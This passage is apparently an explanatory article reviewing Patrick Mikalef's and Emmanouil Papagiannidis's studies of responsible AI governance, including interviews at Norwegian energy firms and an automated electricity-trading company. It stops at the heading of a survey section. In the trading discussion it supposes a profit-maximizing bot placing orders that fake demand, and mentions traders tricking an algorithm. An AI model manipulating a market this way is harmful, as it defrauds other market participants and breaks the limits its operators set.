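# Patrick Mikalef's studies of responsible AI practices in organizations

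## What the studies mean by responsible AI governance

Responsible AI governance means the rules, roles and routines an organization uses to develop, apply and monitor artificial intelligence in line with principles such as fairness and transparency. It is a topic in information systems, the academic study of how organizations use computing. Patrick Mikalef, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, has written on it since the early 2020s. Mikalef came to the topic from business research, and Mikalef's NTNU staff page lists the strategic use of information systems and the business value of IT as main interests.

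Much of the evidence on what firms do comes from Emmanouil Papagiannidis, a former software developer whose doctorate Mikalef supervised between 2020 and 2024. His thesis, *Responsible AI Governance in practice* (Papagiannidis, 2024), brings together six main papers, all co-authored by Mikalef. Its central question is how a firm can gain a competitive advantage through responsible AI governance, so good results in the studies include lower costs and better firm performance as well as fairness and privacy.

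These studies address the practical problem that a published principle states that a firm's AI should be fair but doesn't specify who has to check, at what stage, against which measure, or what should happen when a system fails the check. Many such principles exist. Mikalef, Conboy, Lundström and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI*, cite a Harvard report that documented 38 initiatives of this kind. In the book chapter *Responsible AI governance*, Mikalef (2024) surveys the literature and finds little knowledge of how such documents turn into concrete actions.

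According to Papagiannidis, few organizations adopt the guidelines because some are too vague to follow and others are too specific to suit most firms. Papagiannidis also argues that companies write their own guidelines and join bodies such as the Partnership on AI partly to persuade lawmakers that they can regulate themselves.

### The seven principles

The studies take their principles largely from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that the European Commission set up and that published its guidelines in 2019. There are seven:

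- accountability
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- human agency and oversight
- privacy and data governance
- technical robustness and safety
- transparency
- societal and environmental well-being

Papagiannidis divides each into narrower requirements and discusses practices that would help meet them. These practices are recommendations drawn from earlier literature, and Papagiannidis did not observe them in firms.

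Accountability has two parts. Auditability means that someone can assess a system's algorithms, data and design. Responsibility means that the organization oversees each stage of deployment and makes a suitable department responsible for it. One practice that supports auditability is checking how data values are distributed and whom the sample represents when the organization acquires the data, so that auditors can later compare one period with another. Responsibility is harder to assign. When software screens job applications, nobody can hold the software answerable for a rejection, and Papagiannidis favours the view that the organization's employees must answer for it.

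Fairness covers accessibility and the absence of unfair bias. Accessibility means that people can use a system whatever their age, gender or abilities. The example given for fairness is an AI team that appoints a specialist to lead its bias testing. Papagiannidis illustrates the need with a recruiting tool that Amazon built to rank applicants. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and in 2015 its own experts discovered that the tool discriminated against women applying for technical jobs.

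Privacy and data governance covers data accuracy, the protection of personal information throughout the data's life, and control over access. A firm can control access with a written protocol that states who may see which data and under what conditions, and that admits only qualified people with a good reason. Data accuracy differs from the other two because a firm that cared only about good forecasts would check its data anyway, so some of what the studies record as responsible governance may just be competent engineering.

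Transparency includes explainability, communication and traceability. Explainability covers both how the system works technically and the human decisions around it, such as where to use it. Communication means that people have the right to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI. Traceability is the ability to follow the data and processes that led to a decision. Developers support it by documenting how they collected and labelled the data and which algorithms they used, so that somebody can find the cause of a mistake. Papagiannidis acknowledges that a model that is easier to explain may be less accurate.

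Papagiannidis distinguishes three forms of human oversight. A "human-in-the-loop" takes part in every decision cycle, a "human-on-the-loop" can intervene during design and maintenance, and a "human-in-command" supervises the system as a whole and may decide not to use it. The principle of robustness requires, among other things, a fallback plan, such as switching to fixed rules or to a human operator. The principle of well-being extends furthest beyond the firm, to energy consumption, working life and democratic institutions.

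### A definition and three kinds of practice

Papagiannidis defines responsible AI governance as a set of practices for documenting how an organization develops, applies and monitors AI. The definition also includes rules and authorities for managing whether the AI functions properly, assuring that it is trustworthy, and overseeing the whole life cycle of data and algorithms, both within and between organizations. Papagiannidis also quotes an older definition, from Schneider and colleagues in 2020, which requires only that a firm's AI sustain and extend the firm's strategies and objectives. A profitable but discriminatory system could count as well governed under that definition. The newer definition excludes such a system only because it requires AI to be "trustworthy", a term defined by the seven principles.

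The studies sort the practices into structural, procedural and relational ones. Structural practices assign roles, decision rights, resources and access. Procedural practices are repeatable steps, such as checking data, testing a model, monitoring its output and documenting changes. Relational practices involve training, communication and cooperation between groups, especially between AI developers and domain experts (the employees who know the business task).

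Amazon's recruiting tool shows why a firm might want all three. Somebody would need the authority to stop the tool (structural). Somebody would need to compare its rankings of men and women before anyone relied on them (procedural). The developers would need to talk to recruiters who knew how few women had applied in the past (relational). The comparison would help only if its result reached someone with the authority to act on it.

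This scheme predates the debate about AI ethics. Company boards are responsible for IT governance, which aligns a firm's technology with its business strategy. In 2013 Tallon and colleagues proposed extending the structures and practices of IT governance to information and dividing them into these same three groups. They linked information governance to benefits in particular business processes, which might in turn affect the firm's performance. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and their co-authors applied the scheme to AI in their study of three energy companies, reasoning that automated decisions bring new roles and risks that the management of hardware, software and data does not cover.

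A drawback of the three borrowed categories is that they group practices by how they work, not by whom they protect. A data check counts as procedural whether it protects an applicant from discrimination or improves a forecast of electricity demand. Papagiannidis also applies the categories inconsistently, placing data quality under procedural practices when reporting what the energy companies did but under structural practices when advising managers.

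### What the literature offers a firm

*Responsible artificial intelligence governance* (Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy, 2025) contains the fullest statement of the scheme. It is a scoping review, which maps a body of research and looks for gaps in it rather than trying to settle one narrow question. The University of Galway's record of the review shows 402 citations in Scopus.

Papagiannidis describes the method in the thesis, which summarizes the review but omits its text because the article was still awaiting publication. The authors combined search terms for responsible AI governance with terms for the organizational perspective, and searched Google Scholar, Scopus, Business Source Complete and other databases, as well as a group of leading information systems journals. They accepted peer-reviewed journal articles and conference papers in English from 2010 onward, and excluded purely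 technical work. After filtering by title and then by abstract, two of the authors independently judged the quality of each remaining paper by its rigour, credibility and relevance. They then entered the findings in a concept matrix, a table for comparing papers by theme.

This procedure limits the result in two ways. It excludes reports, which leaves out company handbooks and consultants' guides, where one might expect to find detailed instructions for practice. Papagiannidis also acknowledges that the sources were mostly Western and that research from China, India and Japan was notably missing.

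The framework that came out of the review links the three kinds of practice to their antecedents (the conditions that shape them) and their effects. In the thesis, Papagiannidis names three antecedents: society's norms and expectations, the organization's own conviction that AI should serve people's interests, and its ability to notice when norms change and adapt its principles in time. Among the effects, Papagiannidis mentions that responsible practices attract investors, while their absence can leave employees anxious about automation and less committed to their work. The framework collects connections that other researchers have proposed or found. It does not measure how strong they are, so a manager could not use it to decide which practice to introduce first.

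Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy find the literature scattered and in places shallow, and conclude that researchers have a limited understanding of how to apply responsible AI principles when a firm designs, executes, monitors and evaluates an AI application. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, a separate scoping review, supports this conclusion and identifies five causes. The guidelines are abstract, values are hard to choose and reconcile, success is hard to measure, the process of building AI is fragmented, and organizations lack people who argue for responsible AI and answer for it. Better procedures could plausibly help with measurement, and clearer roles with fragmentation and accountability, but neither settles a conflict between values, such as how much accuracy a firm should give up for the sake of an explanation.

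### Starting from harm, or from the technology

Mikalef has also approached the gap from two other directions in editorials for the *European Journal of Information Systems*. In the first, Mikalef, Conboy, Lundström and colleagues argue that their field has concentrated on the benefits of technology and treated its harms as outliers. They propose studying AI's "dark side", meaning its negative and unintended consequences. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had taught it racist and misogynist phrases. Scandals like this one prompted many of the principles. Mikalef and colleagues propose starting instead from each principle, asking what harm would follow from neglecting it, and building the safeguard before the harm occurs.

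On fairness, Mikalef and his coauthors observe that most studies of bias look at a single decision, such as one round of hiring. But the harm depends on when the bias occurs. Losing a bonus in the last year or two of a thirty-year career does relatively little harm, whereas the same bias in the first year may deny someone the training on which the rest of the career depends. A firm that tests each decision separately would miss this difference. They want researchers to turn the principles into concrete governance practices, and they note that empirical studies inside organizations are still scarce. The editorial sets a research agenda and does not test any practices.

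The second editorial, *Responsible AI starts with the artifact* (Mikalef, Benlian, Conboy and colleagues, 2025), is more critical of current frameworks. "Artifact" is the field's word for the technology under study, here the AI system itself. According to a reader's published notes, the editorial objects to the frameworks' "principles-first approach", which starts with principles such as fairness or transparency and requires every system to conform. It describes contemporary AI as inscrutable, continually learning and autonomous, and calls these traits "antithetical to some of the key principles". It proposes that researchers start with the properties of the particular system, whether it predicts, generates content or acts as an agent.

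This challenge bears directly on the earlier work. Mikalef and Conboy, who helped write it, also wrote the 2022 editorial and the 2025 review, and the review appeared within weeks of the challenge. Explainability is affected most, because if nobody can reconstruct why a model gave its answer, no procedure will let a firm meet that requirement in full. Continued learning makes a one-time audit less reliable, since a system that passed in January may behave differently in June. Autonomy makes it harder to keep a human in the loop, because a person can hardly approve every step of a system that a firm bought to act unprompted.

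Much of the governance still works despite this objection. A firm can name a responsible manager, restrict access to data, record where the training data came from and tell customers that they are talking to a machine, all without knowing how the model works internally. Part of the objection had also appeared in the earlier work, since the 2022 editorial listed constantly changing algorithms among the obstacles to explanation. The objection therefore weakens the idea that one list of requirements fits every system, but it does not give a firm a reason to drop the principles, because even someone who starts from the technology must eventually decide which of its properties are acceptable. The notes on the editorial include the same criticism and add that it contains no worked example of the alternative.

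All four empirical studies predate this challenge. The two case studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares open questions and follows up on the answers. The two surveys use structural equation models, which estimate links between concepts, each measured with several survey questions. Papagiannidis places the second survey's respondents in Scandinavia in one passage and in Western Europe and the United States in others. The table lists Western Europe and the United States, as the results chapter does.

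| Study | Year | Method | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance at three energy companies | 2022 | Comparative case study | 15 interviews in Norway |
| Automated energy trading | 2023 | Single case study | 14 interviews at one Norwegian firm |
| First survey | 2022 (answers from 2021) | Questionnaire and structural equation model | 144 Nordic firms |
| Second survey | 2024 (answers from 2023) | Questionnaire and structural equation model | 329 respondents in Western Europe and the United States |

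## Governance practices at three Norwegian energy companies

The comparison of three energy companies began with a study of one. In *Deploying AI Governance practices*, Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues (2021) interviewed five people at a Norwegian power company about how it built and ran its AI. The same five authors, including Mikalef, then added two firms and ten interviews in *Toward AI Governance* (Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues, 2022), which calls the firms Companies A, B and C. Company A is almost certainly the original firm, because its first five interviewees have the same roles as the five from 2021, although the 2021 paper reports about 500 employees and the 2022 paper reports 200.

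Company A produces hydropower and wind power and uses consumption forecasts to trade energy. Company B, the largest, with 530 employees, produces and distributes renewable energy. Company C has 100 employees and sells digital services that help customers use less energy, for instance by controlling car charging and home heating.

The researchers interviewed seven people at Company A, five at Company B and three at Company C. The interviews took place over Zoom, lasted about 55 minutes on average, and covered the business value of AI, data management and technical controls. The researchers also checked what people told them against annual reports and other company documents. Three of the researchers then independently labelled passages in the transcripts so that they could group them. They merged an initial 200 labels into 95. For example, they combined "working with domain experts" and "domain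 experts lead projects" into one label about experts leading a project to ensure its quality.

The researchers sorted the labels under headings that included structural, procedural and relational practices. They had chosen these three categories in advance, so the interviews could provide examples of each but were unlikely to show that the categories were wrong. The three question topics did not include the seven principles. Much of what the interviewees described still fits under the principles, though their descriptions cover some principles far more than others.

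### What the firms did under each principle

Robustness has the most evidence, although most of the practices are also ordinary good engineering. Company A runs its machine learning pipelines (the automated sequences that collect data, train models and check their output) in the cloud, and keeps local versions ready in case the cloud fails. A developer there said that "things fail much more often than you would think". The team also tests its models on live data after deployment, and domain experts review the results. Company C runs unit tests, which are small automatic checks that software behaves as intended, on its AI. It also restricts when developers may release changes that affect the AI's behaviour, to prevent releases just before a big event. Company B still uses conventional methods alongside AI and plans to replace them gradually. All three firms prefer to correct data at the source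 instead of cleaning it afterwards.

After an incident, Company A's developers meet with people from the rest of the organization to discuss what happened and what the consequences were, and then the developers look for the cause. In all three firms, domain experts lead the AI projects, so the person in charge understands the work the model is meant to support. But Company A had not settled who was responsible for managing its data, and when Papagiannidis and colleagues first studied it, it had no fixed procedure for building AI. "There is no formula, we just go as it feels right," an engineer told them. Developers relied on general guidelines and a wiki, and the firm abandoned many small projects. Neither paper reports who would be held responsible for an automated decision that harmed somebody, which an incident meeting can leave unsettled even when it finds the technical cause.

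Privacy was a serious concern only at Company C, which handles customers' personal data. It has a dedicated privacy team, which introduced procedures for transforming and storing data. When the company was smaller, almost every employee could see the data. It restricted access as it grew, and employees may now have to ask a supervisor for data. But the data scientist interviewed there said that data scientists and developers usually get "access to basically everything because we work on everything". The restrictions therefore do more to prevent casual browsing than to limit the people who handle the most data. Company A built its applications with little or no sensitive data, partly to avoid worrying about future changes in regulation.

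The interviews yielded almost nothing about fairness. Papagiannidis and colleagues describe no test of whether a system treats some people worse than others. One likely reason is that the firms work mostly with environmental data, which anyone can obtain or buy. Company B, for example, has a model that monitors the sound of equipment for early signs of a fault, and its errors wouldn't discriminate against any group of people. This explanation works less well for Company C, whose systems make decisions for households. If its models had been trained mainly on data from homes with electric cars, for instance, they might serve other homes badly. The interview questions may also be part of the reason, since people seldom bring up fairness when asked about business value and data management. Fairness is still an issue for the energy sector as a whole, and Ofgem, the British energy regulator, includes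 fair deployment among the aims of its guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, updated in May 2026.

All three firms use dashboards to make their AI more transparent. At Company A, domain experts help design them so that employees see alerts and explanations of historical data. Developers get separate warnings about technical failures, such as a data stream that has stopped. Papagiannidis and colleagues argue that dashboards make opaque models less of a problem because people can spot odd results. People can spot a strange forecast on a chart, but the chart doesn't show why the model produced it. Papagiannidis and colleagues also acknowledge that not all the firms gave real attention to explaining results, since other tasks seemed more urgent. Company C gave it the most attention because its customers asked for it.

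### How a customer gets an answer

The head of analytics at Company C gave an example of what can anger customers. After a break, a customer's car starts charging and the heating comes back on, but an hour later the price of electricity is high and the cost mounts.

If this customer asks the company why the machine made that choice, the question goes to a customer service employee, who did not build the model and could not work out the reason from its code. The development team has therefore added ways of explaining the AI's decisions, which the employee uses to answer the customer. The company also collects customers' questions and uses them to improve its services. The data scientist gave the example of a customer who was spending a lot on a water boiler and wanted to be able to control it.

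This is the study's clearest case of a firm acting on a principle to benefit someone outside the firm. However, Papagiannidis and colleagues do not report which method produces the explanations, whether anyone checks their accuracy, or whether the customer can contest the bill and have the decision reversed.

### Obstacles and the firms' responses

| Obstacle | What the interviewees described | What the firms did |
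|---|---|---|
| Fear of replacement | Employees at Company A believed that AI would automate their jobs away | Held regular meetings on what AI cannot do and why the firm needs their expertise |
| Distrust | Experienced staff at Company B resented a newcomer telling them how to work | Ran workshops and explained how the models work |
| Inflated expectations | Users at Company B expected unrealistic predictions | Spent months training users and explaining what a statistical output is |
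| Incompatible tools | Developers at Company A used different languages and did not share code | Agreed on common tools in workshops and wrote a shared wiki |
| Missing data | Teams lacked data for some models | Bought data from vendors and combined several sources |
| Legal limits | The law barred the firms from using AI to speculate on energy prices, and Company C held personal data | Kept to permitted uses; Company C formed its privacy team |
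| Cost | Companies B and C found it expensive to add AI features | Built narrow tools and reused parts of pipelines; Company B kept Excel for many processes |

Papagiannidis and colleagues also compile their own list of challenges, with a "recommended action" and a "desired outcome" for each. They present the actions as followed by the firms collectively, so readers can't tell which firm did what. For legal constraints, for example, they recommend clear data management roles, which Company A lacked. The outcomes are things the firms wanted, and the list gives no evidence that a particular action produced them.

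When employees at Company A feared being replaced, the chief AI officer told them that the team had come to help and would not automate them away, and said afterwards that this "helped a lot". But in the 2021 paper, the company's project manager said that algorithms had taken over part of the employees' job. Both statements can be true, because a job can survive the loss of some of its tasks, but an employee could reasonably find the second one worrying. None of the interviewees spoke as an employee who had feared for a job, so it's hard to know whether the reassurance reduced the fear or only the complaints.

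Company C reported no fear of AI, based on the impressions of two managers and a data scientist. Papagiannidis and colleagues suggest two reasons: new employees go through extensive training, and people who apply already know that the company relies on AI. The second reason probably matters more, since Companies A and B also trained their staff. Company C could recruit people who had chosen to work with AI, while the head of data analytics at Company B was trying to change the habits of people who had worked the same way for 20 years. An established firm can copy Company C's training, but it can't replace its whole workforce with people who chose to work with AI.

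Later work suggests that poor understanding of AI persisted after these early projects. Kragh (2026), in *I am not scared of AI. I am scared of stupid people*, reports on Jonas Hammerschmidt's case study of four large Norwegian companies, including the energy company Equinor. Hammerschmidt found that the main bottleneck for responsible AI was a lack of knowledge about it, and specialists feared that senior managers were making decisions without understanding what AI can do. In the 2022 study, by contrast, the people who misunderstood AI were its end users, perhaps partly because managers and developers answered the questions.

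The technical obstacles have also persisted. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (Sami, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week case study, conducted in 2025, of a mid-sized European energy company that was beginning to adopt AI and had more than 100 information systems and platforms. The state of its data, the difficulty of connecting systems, and the need for validation and human review affected which of 41 possible uses of AI it could pursue.

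### Trade-offs

A machine learning engineer at Company A said that when operators may change a model's decision, "the performance gets much worse". This conflicts with the principle of human oversight, and Papagiannidis and colleagues recommend human involvement when uncertainty is high. The engineer's answer was to make sure operators understand the model and agree with how the team developed it. This is sensible if operators override good decisions out of distrust, but it would defeat the purpose of oversight if they learned never to object.

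The engineer gave no figures and did not say how the company measured performance. A firm could investigate by recording every override and its reason, then comparing the result with the one the model would have produced. It should look at unusual days separately, because overrides that slightly reduce average performance might still prevent a rare and expensive failure.

Company A also puts the safety of its predictions ahead of profit, so it designs its models to reduce errors rather than increase margins. Papagiannidis and colleagues don't say how much profit, if any, the company gave up. A company that plans hydropower production and trades on its forecasts presumably loses money when they are wrong, so the cautious model may also be the more profitable one. Showing that the company sacrificed profit would require an example of a more profitable model that it rejected.

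Restricting access to data can slow work down. A developer at Company A described lacking access when they needed it, then having to wait and try again. Papagiannidis and colleagues attribute this delay to the company's unclear roles rather than the restrictions. Naming someone to approve requests might make access both faster and better controlled. At Company C, speed and privacy conflict more directly, because asking a supervisor takes time even when roles are clear. The company lets developers see nearly everything, which keeps development fast, and accepts a greater risk to privacy.

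The firms also had to decide how much to depend on outside suppliers. Company A's chief AI officer feared that a software company would use Company A's data and expertise to build a product and sell it to Company A's rivals. Developing everything internally would have taken too long, so Company A rents cloud services and builds its own models on top of them. Company C does much the same, because running data centres is beyond its expertise. Company B tried cloud services, found them too inflexible and moved to a different database system.

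Keeping the models in-house also helps accountability, because the people who can explain a model work for the firm that uses it. But the motive was commercial, and keeping models secret from competitors could also prevent independent auditors from examining them.

### How strong the evidence is

Papagiannidis and colleagues conclude that AI helped the firms cut maintenance costs, develop systems more flexibly, trust their results more and gain an edge over competitors. The evidence is mostly what the interviewees said. For example, the head of data analytics at Company B said that a cost of around two million a year had fallen to around ten thousand, but the quotation does not include the currency or what the cost covered. That is a fall of 99.5%, whereas a colleague cited an estimate from other industries of a 20% to 30% saving on maintenance. The larger figure probably refers to one narrow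 expense, and it may leave out what the company spent on building the system.

The interviewees also had reason to see the projects favourably, because the researchers looked for people in key positions who understood AI and had contributed to its development. They interviewed seven managers or heads of department and eight developers, engineers and analysts. They describe some of these people as domain experts, but the list of roles includes no plant operator, energy trader or customer. The study's account of frightened or distrustful employees therefore comes from the people who were trying to gain their support.

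All three companies were Norwegian energy firms with AI teams of similar size and experience, which makes some comparisons more informative. For instance, nationality or sector can't easily explain why employees feared AI at Company A but not at Company C. But the study included no similar firm without these practices, so it cannot show that the practices caused the benefits. Papagiannidis and colleagues concede that the findings may not generalize beyond one sector, that the interviews captured a single moment, and that firms with more sensitive data might face other challenges. In the thesis, Papagiannidis adds that the companies' short history with AI and their gradual approach may have made their experiences more positive.

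These weaknesses are common in the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. By comparison, 15 interviews across three companies is a small sample, and Company C's customer explanations, the best example of transparency, rest on three interviews.

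Each system also performed only one narrow task, such as forecasting demand, detecting a fault or suggesting a decision. Forecasts are relatively easy to test because a company can compare the predicted consumption with what customers actually use. Firms that use AI to write text or carry out long tasks often have no such result to check against, so they could adopt Company A's backup systems but would need other ways to find errors.

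The 2022 article uses the term "AI governance" and borrows a definition of it as "a variety of tools, solutions, and levers that influence AI development and applications". Like the older definition from Schneider and colleagues, this one does not require the AI to be fair. Papagiannidis's 2024 thesis presents the same interviews as evidence of how *responsible* AI governance works in practice. The new label suits Company C's privacy team and its explanations to customers, but it suits Company A's shared programming tools much less well, because the problem the developers described was that they could not use one another's code.

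## Interviews on the harmful effects of automated energy trading

For their second case study, *Uncovering the dark side of AI-based decision-making*, Papagiannidis, Mikalef and colleagues (2023) interviewed AI managers, traders and developers at a Norwegian firm that lets software buy and sell electricity. They asked more directly about harm than in their first study, and sorted the negative or unintended consequences into three clusters: the nature of work, conflicts and effects, and responsibility. The article extends a 2022 conference paper based on eight interviews and continues the "dark side" research that Mikalef called for in his 2022 editorial.

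### The firm and the interviews

The firm has about 500 employees and is an intermediary between energy producers and industrial customers. It is presumably separate from Company A, which also trades energy and has a chief AI officer, because Papagiannidis counts four companies across the two case studies.

The 14 interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. The interviewees were four managers, seven engineers and data scientists, and three traders. Each trader had been with the firm for three years, and the firm had used AI for five, so none of them had traded there before it adopted AI. The firm also preferred to hire traders who knew both computing and finance. The three traders could describe working alongside the software but could say little about how it had affected the firm's older traders.

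The questions covered trading before AI, then the use of AI and its effects on the interviewees, and finally its negative aspects, including fears and tensions between departments. People who are asked about their fears will usually name some, so the answers show which fears existed but not how common or serious they were. In the thesis, Papagiannidis acknowledges the slant, describing this study as having a "negative incline" towards AI and the three-company study as having a positive one.

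Papagiannidis and colleagues loaded the transcripts into NVivo, a program for organizing qualitative data, and used axial coding, which links related passages into categories. They arrived at 15 observations in the three clusters and assigned each to one or more of four levels: the individual, relations between people, the organization, and society. They do not report how many interviewees supported each observation, so a single remark can count as much as a widely shared view.

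### What the software decides

The firm's trading bots place orders in the intraday market, where companies buy and sell power for delivery later the same day. The chief AI officer said that people can't do this by hand because good bids vanish before they appear on the screen. A trader expected the work to get even harder, because the market was about to replace hourly products with 15-minute ones. The firm also uses models to make forecasts, such as how much power a wind farm will produce.

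Traders still sell power, forecast consumption and watch the automated decisions on dashboards. The firm moved most decisions to AI, partly to avoid risky human ones, and kept some manual trading so that traders would not feel replaced. For some decisions, the software offers options and a person chooses among them. Papagiannidis and colleagues do not specify which decisions these are, but human choice would suit a plan for the next day better than a bid that disappears within a second. Legal scholars writing on Oxford Law Blogs likewise describe algorithmic trading as still mostly a hybrid of human and machine.

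The bots also made traders and developers more dependent on each other. Traders judged the system's results, helped calibrate its data and suggested features, so they helped build the software that was taking over their work. One trader said that colleagues studied the system's unexpected behaviour to improve the algorithm "instead of themselves becoming better traders". The developers felt pressure to show results. They also tried to stay on good terms with the traders because they did not want to be blamed for taking away part of the traders' job.

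### The nature of work

The firm moved traders to another department and set up a monitoring room, where they look for patterns and anomalies. Papagiannidis and colleagues argue that traders who rarely trade by hand will lose their competence.

This loss would also weaken the firm's defences. One trader explained that somebody might trick the algorithm into gradually raising or lowering its price, and that a human trader would notice this more easily because they could see the "tells". If traders lose this skill, the monitoring room becomes less useful. The 2022 paper similarly warned that deskilling could leave society vulnerable when AI malfunctions or is attacked. But the 2023 article presents deskilling as a challenge for the coming years, and does not test whether any trader had become worse at trading.

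The interviewees also discussed unemployment as a future possibility, and none described a dismissal. The chief AI officer said one could expect automation to make people jobless, and a trader thought it might reduce some positions. Papagiannidis and colleagues add that traders are likely to lose interest in work they did not sign up for, but they don't quote any trader who had lost interest.

Two managers described disappointments with AI that had already occurred. The quality control manager had expected AI to be more profitable, and another manager reported that tests of AI for predicting water flow into hydropower plants had given negative results. The same cluster includes hacking, based on a data scientist who knew of two other companies in the sector that had been hacked. The quotation does not establish that the attackers targeted AI.

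The firm responded to the fear of replacement with workshops on how the AI works and why the firm had adopted it. For the longer term, Papagiannidis and colleagues recommend moving displaced employees to other positions and giving traders time for back-testing, or running a strategy on past data to see how it would have performed. Back-testing would keep traders thinking about the market and let them improve the algorithms. It would do less to preserve their ability to trade manually under pressure, which the firm would need if the software failed.

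### Conflicts and their effects

The most detailed account of conflict comes from one of the three traders, who had previously worked at a different company where people traded manually. Some colleagues there refused to buy because the price had been falling for five days, even though the models forecast that it would end up above the market price and back-tests did not support following the trend. When the market moved against the traders who used models, the others told them not to believe the algorithms. The trader who described this conflict between AI users and non-users sided with the models, and the article does not include the other side's account.

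The problems inside the firm sound milder. A data scientist needed time to learn the traders' vocabulary and struggled to explain machine learning to them. An engineer said the results sometimes "do not really make sense", which made them hard to justify to users. Papagiannidis and colleagues also expect conflict between managers, who want reliable automation, and traders, who don't want to lose the most interesting part of their job. As evidence, they quote a manager who preferred to use AI for most trading, but no trader who objected.

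Papagiannidis and colleagues list "portfolio risks" among the dark sides of AI trading, but one of these risks comes from people. Traders who can earn a large bonus may gamble, and the trader from the manual firm described an attitude in which losing everything one year in five "is ok". The firm that automated its trading had given decisions to the software partly to reduce such gambling.

The social effects have the weakest support. Electricity flows towards higher prices, so a Nordic producer may sell to Germany and leave less power at home, whether a person or a program places the order. Papagiannidis and colleagues say they demonstrated socio-economic effects and that the firm's actions influenced how its clients used energy, but they interviewed no clients and report no consumption data. Keegan, Iredale and Naudé (2023), in *Examining the dark force consequences of AI as a new actor*,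 were better placed to study effects between businesses because their 34 interviews included both buyers and suppliers of AI marketing tools.

The firm tried to build trust by holding meetings about its plans and giving operators tools to compare the software's options before accepting one. Papagiannidis and colleagues also warn developers against overwhelming traders with information. These measures address misunderstanding, but they wouldn't resolve a dispute over who should make the trades, because the two sides may already understand each other.

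### Who answers for a loss

One of the firm's engineers said it had no distinct roles for its AI work. When asked who should be responsible for automated trades, a manager guessed the head of the energy management department, and a data scientist said it was "a good question". Papagiannidis and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty to a lack of tools for explaining the AI's decisions, and recommend that developers provide them.

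The chief AI officer said that the firm had been forecasting production for wind farms without understanding how poorly the model worked, and that it had noticed the problem late and at "a very high cost". A data scientist said that such a system can miss ice on the turbines or new software that changes how a company operates them. Papagiannidis and colleagues do not state whether either of these caused the firm's problem, how much it cost, or who was held responsible.

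An example with invented figures shows how a bad forecast becomes a trading loss. Suppose a model predicts that a wind farm will produce 100 megawatt-hours in one hour, and a bot sells that amount at €50 each. Ice cuts production to 60, and the firm has to buy the missing 40 at €120 each. It takes in €5,000, spends €4,800 and keeps €200. With an accurate forecast it would have sold 60 and kept €3,000, so the error costs €2,800. If the same error happens every hour for a day before anyone notices, the cost reaches €67,200.

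| Person | Could have known | Could have controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | That ice was likely, and that production was below the forecast if the dashboard showed it | Stopping or correcting the trades, given the authority and enough time |
| Developer | Which conditions the model ignored, and how large its recent errors were | Automatic warnings about growing errors, and withdrawal of a failing model |
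| Manager | Whether anyone had the job of checking forecasts and passing on news from the wind farm | The decision to use the model, limits on the size of trades, and the division of duties |

In this example the manager should answer for most of the loss, because it grew in the absence of a routine that only a manager could have required. The judgement would change if the developer had ignored a warning, or if the trader had known about the ice and been able to stop the bot but done nothing. In their practical advice, Papagiannidis and colleagues instead call the traders the "accountable employees", without arguing for it. Yet the firm had taken most decisions away from the traders, so this would make them answer for trades they did not choose and may not have had time to stop.

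In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Hall distinguishes between a model that fails to do what people asked and one that does what they asked when the request itself was a mistake. The wind forecast was a failure of the first kind, and a developer could have detected it by comparing predictions with actual production.

One trader worried about market manipulation, which could happen even when an algorithm works as intended. If its instructions were only to maximize profit, it might place many orders in a pattern that gives a false impression of many buyers, which is illegal. Tests of its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever set the goal and approved the limits. None of the interviewees reported that the firm's software had manipulated the market in this way.

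The firm already took precautions by choosing explainable AI over options with higher margins and unknown risks, and by limiting what the algorithms could do. Papagiannidis and colleagues report that employees did not see responsibility as a major problem, because the sector has strict regulations and extensive documentation of how the AI should behave. This seems inconsistent with their description of responsibility as "a real concern". Both could be true if the rules covered ordinary trades well but left unclear who would be responsible for an unusual one. Better explanations, like Company A's incident meetings, can reveal the cause of a failure without establishing who is responsible for it.

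### Whether weak governance caused the harms

In the thesis abstract, Papagiannidis presents these results as the negative consequences of AI "in the absence of" responsible AI governance. The study's design cannot support this claim because, like the three-company study, it does not compare firms with better and worse governance.

The firm is also a poor example of a company without governance, since it trained its staff, limited its algorithms and checked automatically for errors. Papagiannidis and colleagues list as a limitation that the firm's experience with AI was generally positive because it had developed the technology slowly and carefully. They also acknowledge that data from a single organization may be biased or incomplete, and they repeat the three-company study's caveats about interviewing people at only one point in time and generalizing from the results.

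An engineer said that the firm at first lacked infrastructure for making its systems reliable and later introduced automatic error detection. This is the closest the article comes to a comparison. It does not include the cost of forecasting errors before and after that change, which would be useful evidence.

Governance could plausibly have prevented some of the harms. Naming a responsible manager would remove much of the confusion about accountability, and routine checks would probably have exposed the bad wind forecasts sooner. Governance is less likely to prevent deskilling and job losses, because a bot still replaces manual trading even when it is well tested and explainable and someone is clearly responsible for it. A firm that trusts its bots may even let them replace more of it.

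Many of the effects do not depend on AI either. *Beyond the hype*, an account of the technology by the energy trading company Centrica Energy, notes that traders automated order routing and portfolio balancing long before AI, with systems that are not strictly AI. Such software can also shift traders from trading to monitoring, place orders in a misleading pattern and leave people arguing about who is to blame. A fixed formula that converts wind speed into expected production would also miss ice on the turbines.

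Two of the problems have more to do with AI itself. Deep learning can produce results that are hard to explain, a problem the scholars on Oxford Law Blogs also raise. Some employees at the firm also thought AI would "magically solve the problem" if they gave it data. To isolate the effects of AI, researchers would need to compare traders who supervise learning systems with traders who supervise older, rule-based ones, and to follow both groups from before they began using the software.

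## Surveys of firms and evidence from outside the energy sector

Interviews at four firms can show what governance looks like, but they can't establish whether firms that govern their AI more carefully also perform better. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and their co-authors looked for that relationship in larger samples, using two questionnaires in which respondents rated statements about their own company from 1 (disagree entirely) to 7 (agree entirely).

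### The Nordic survey

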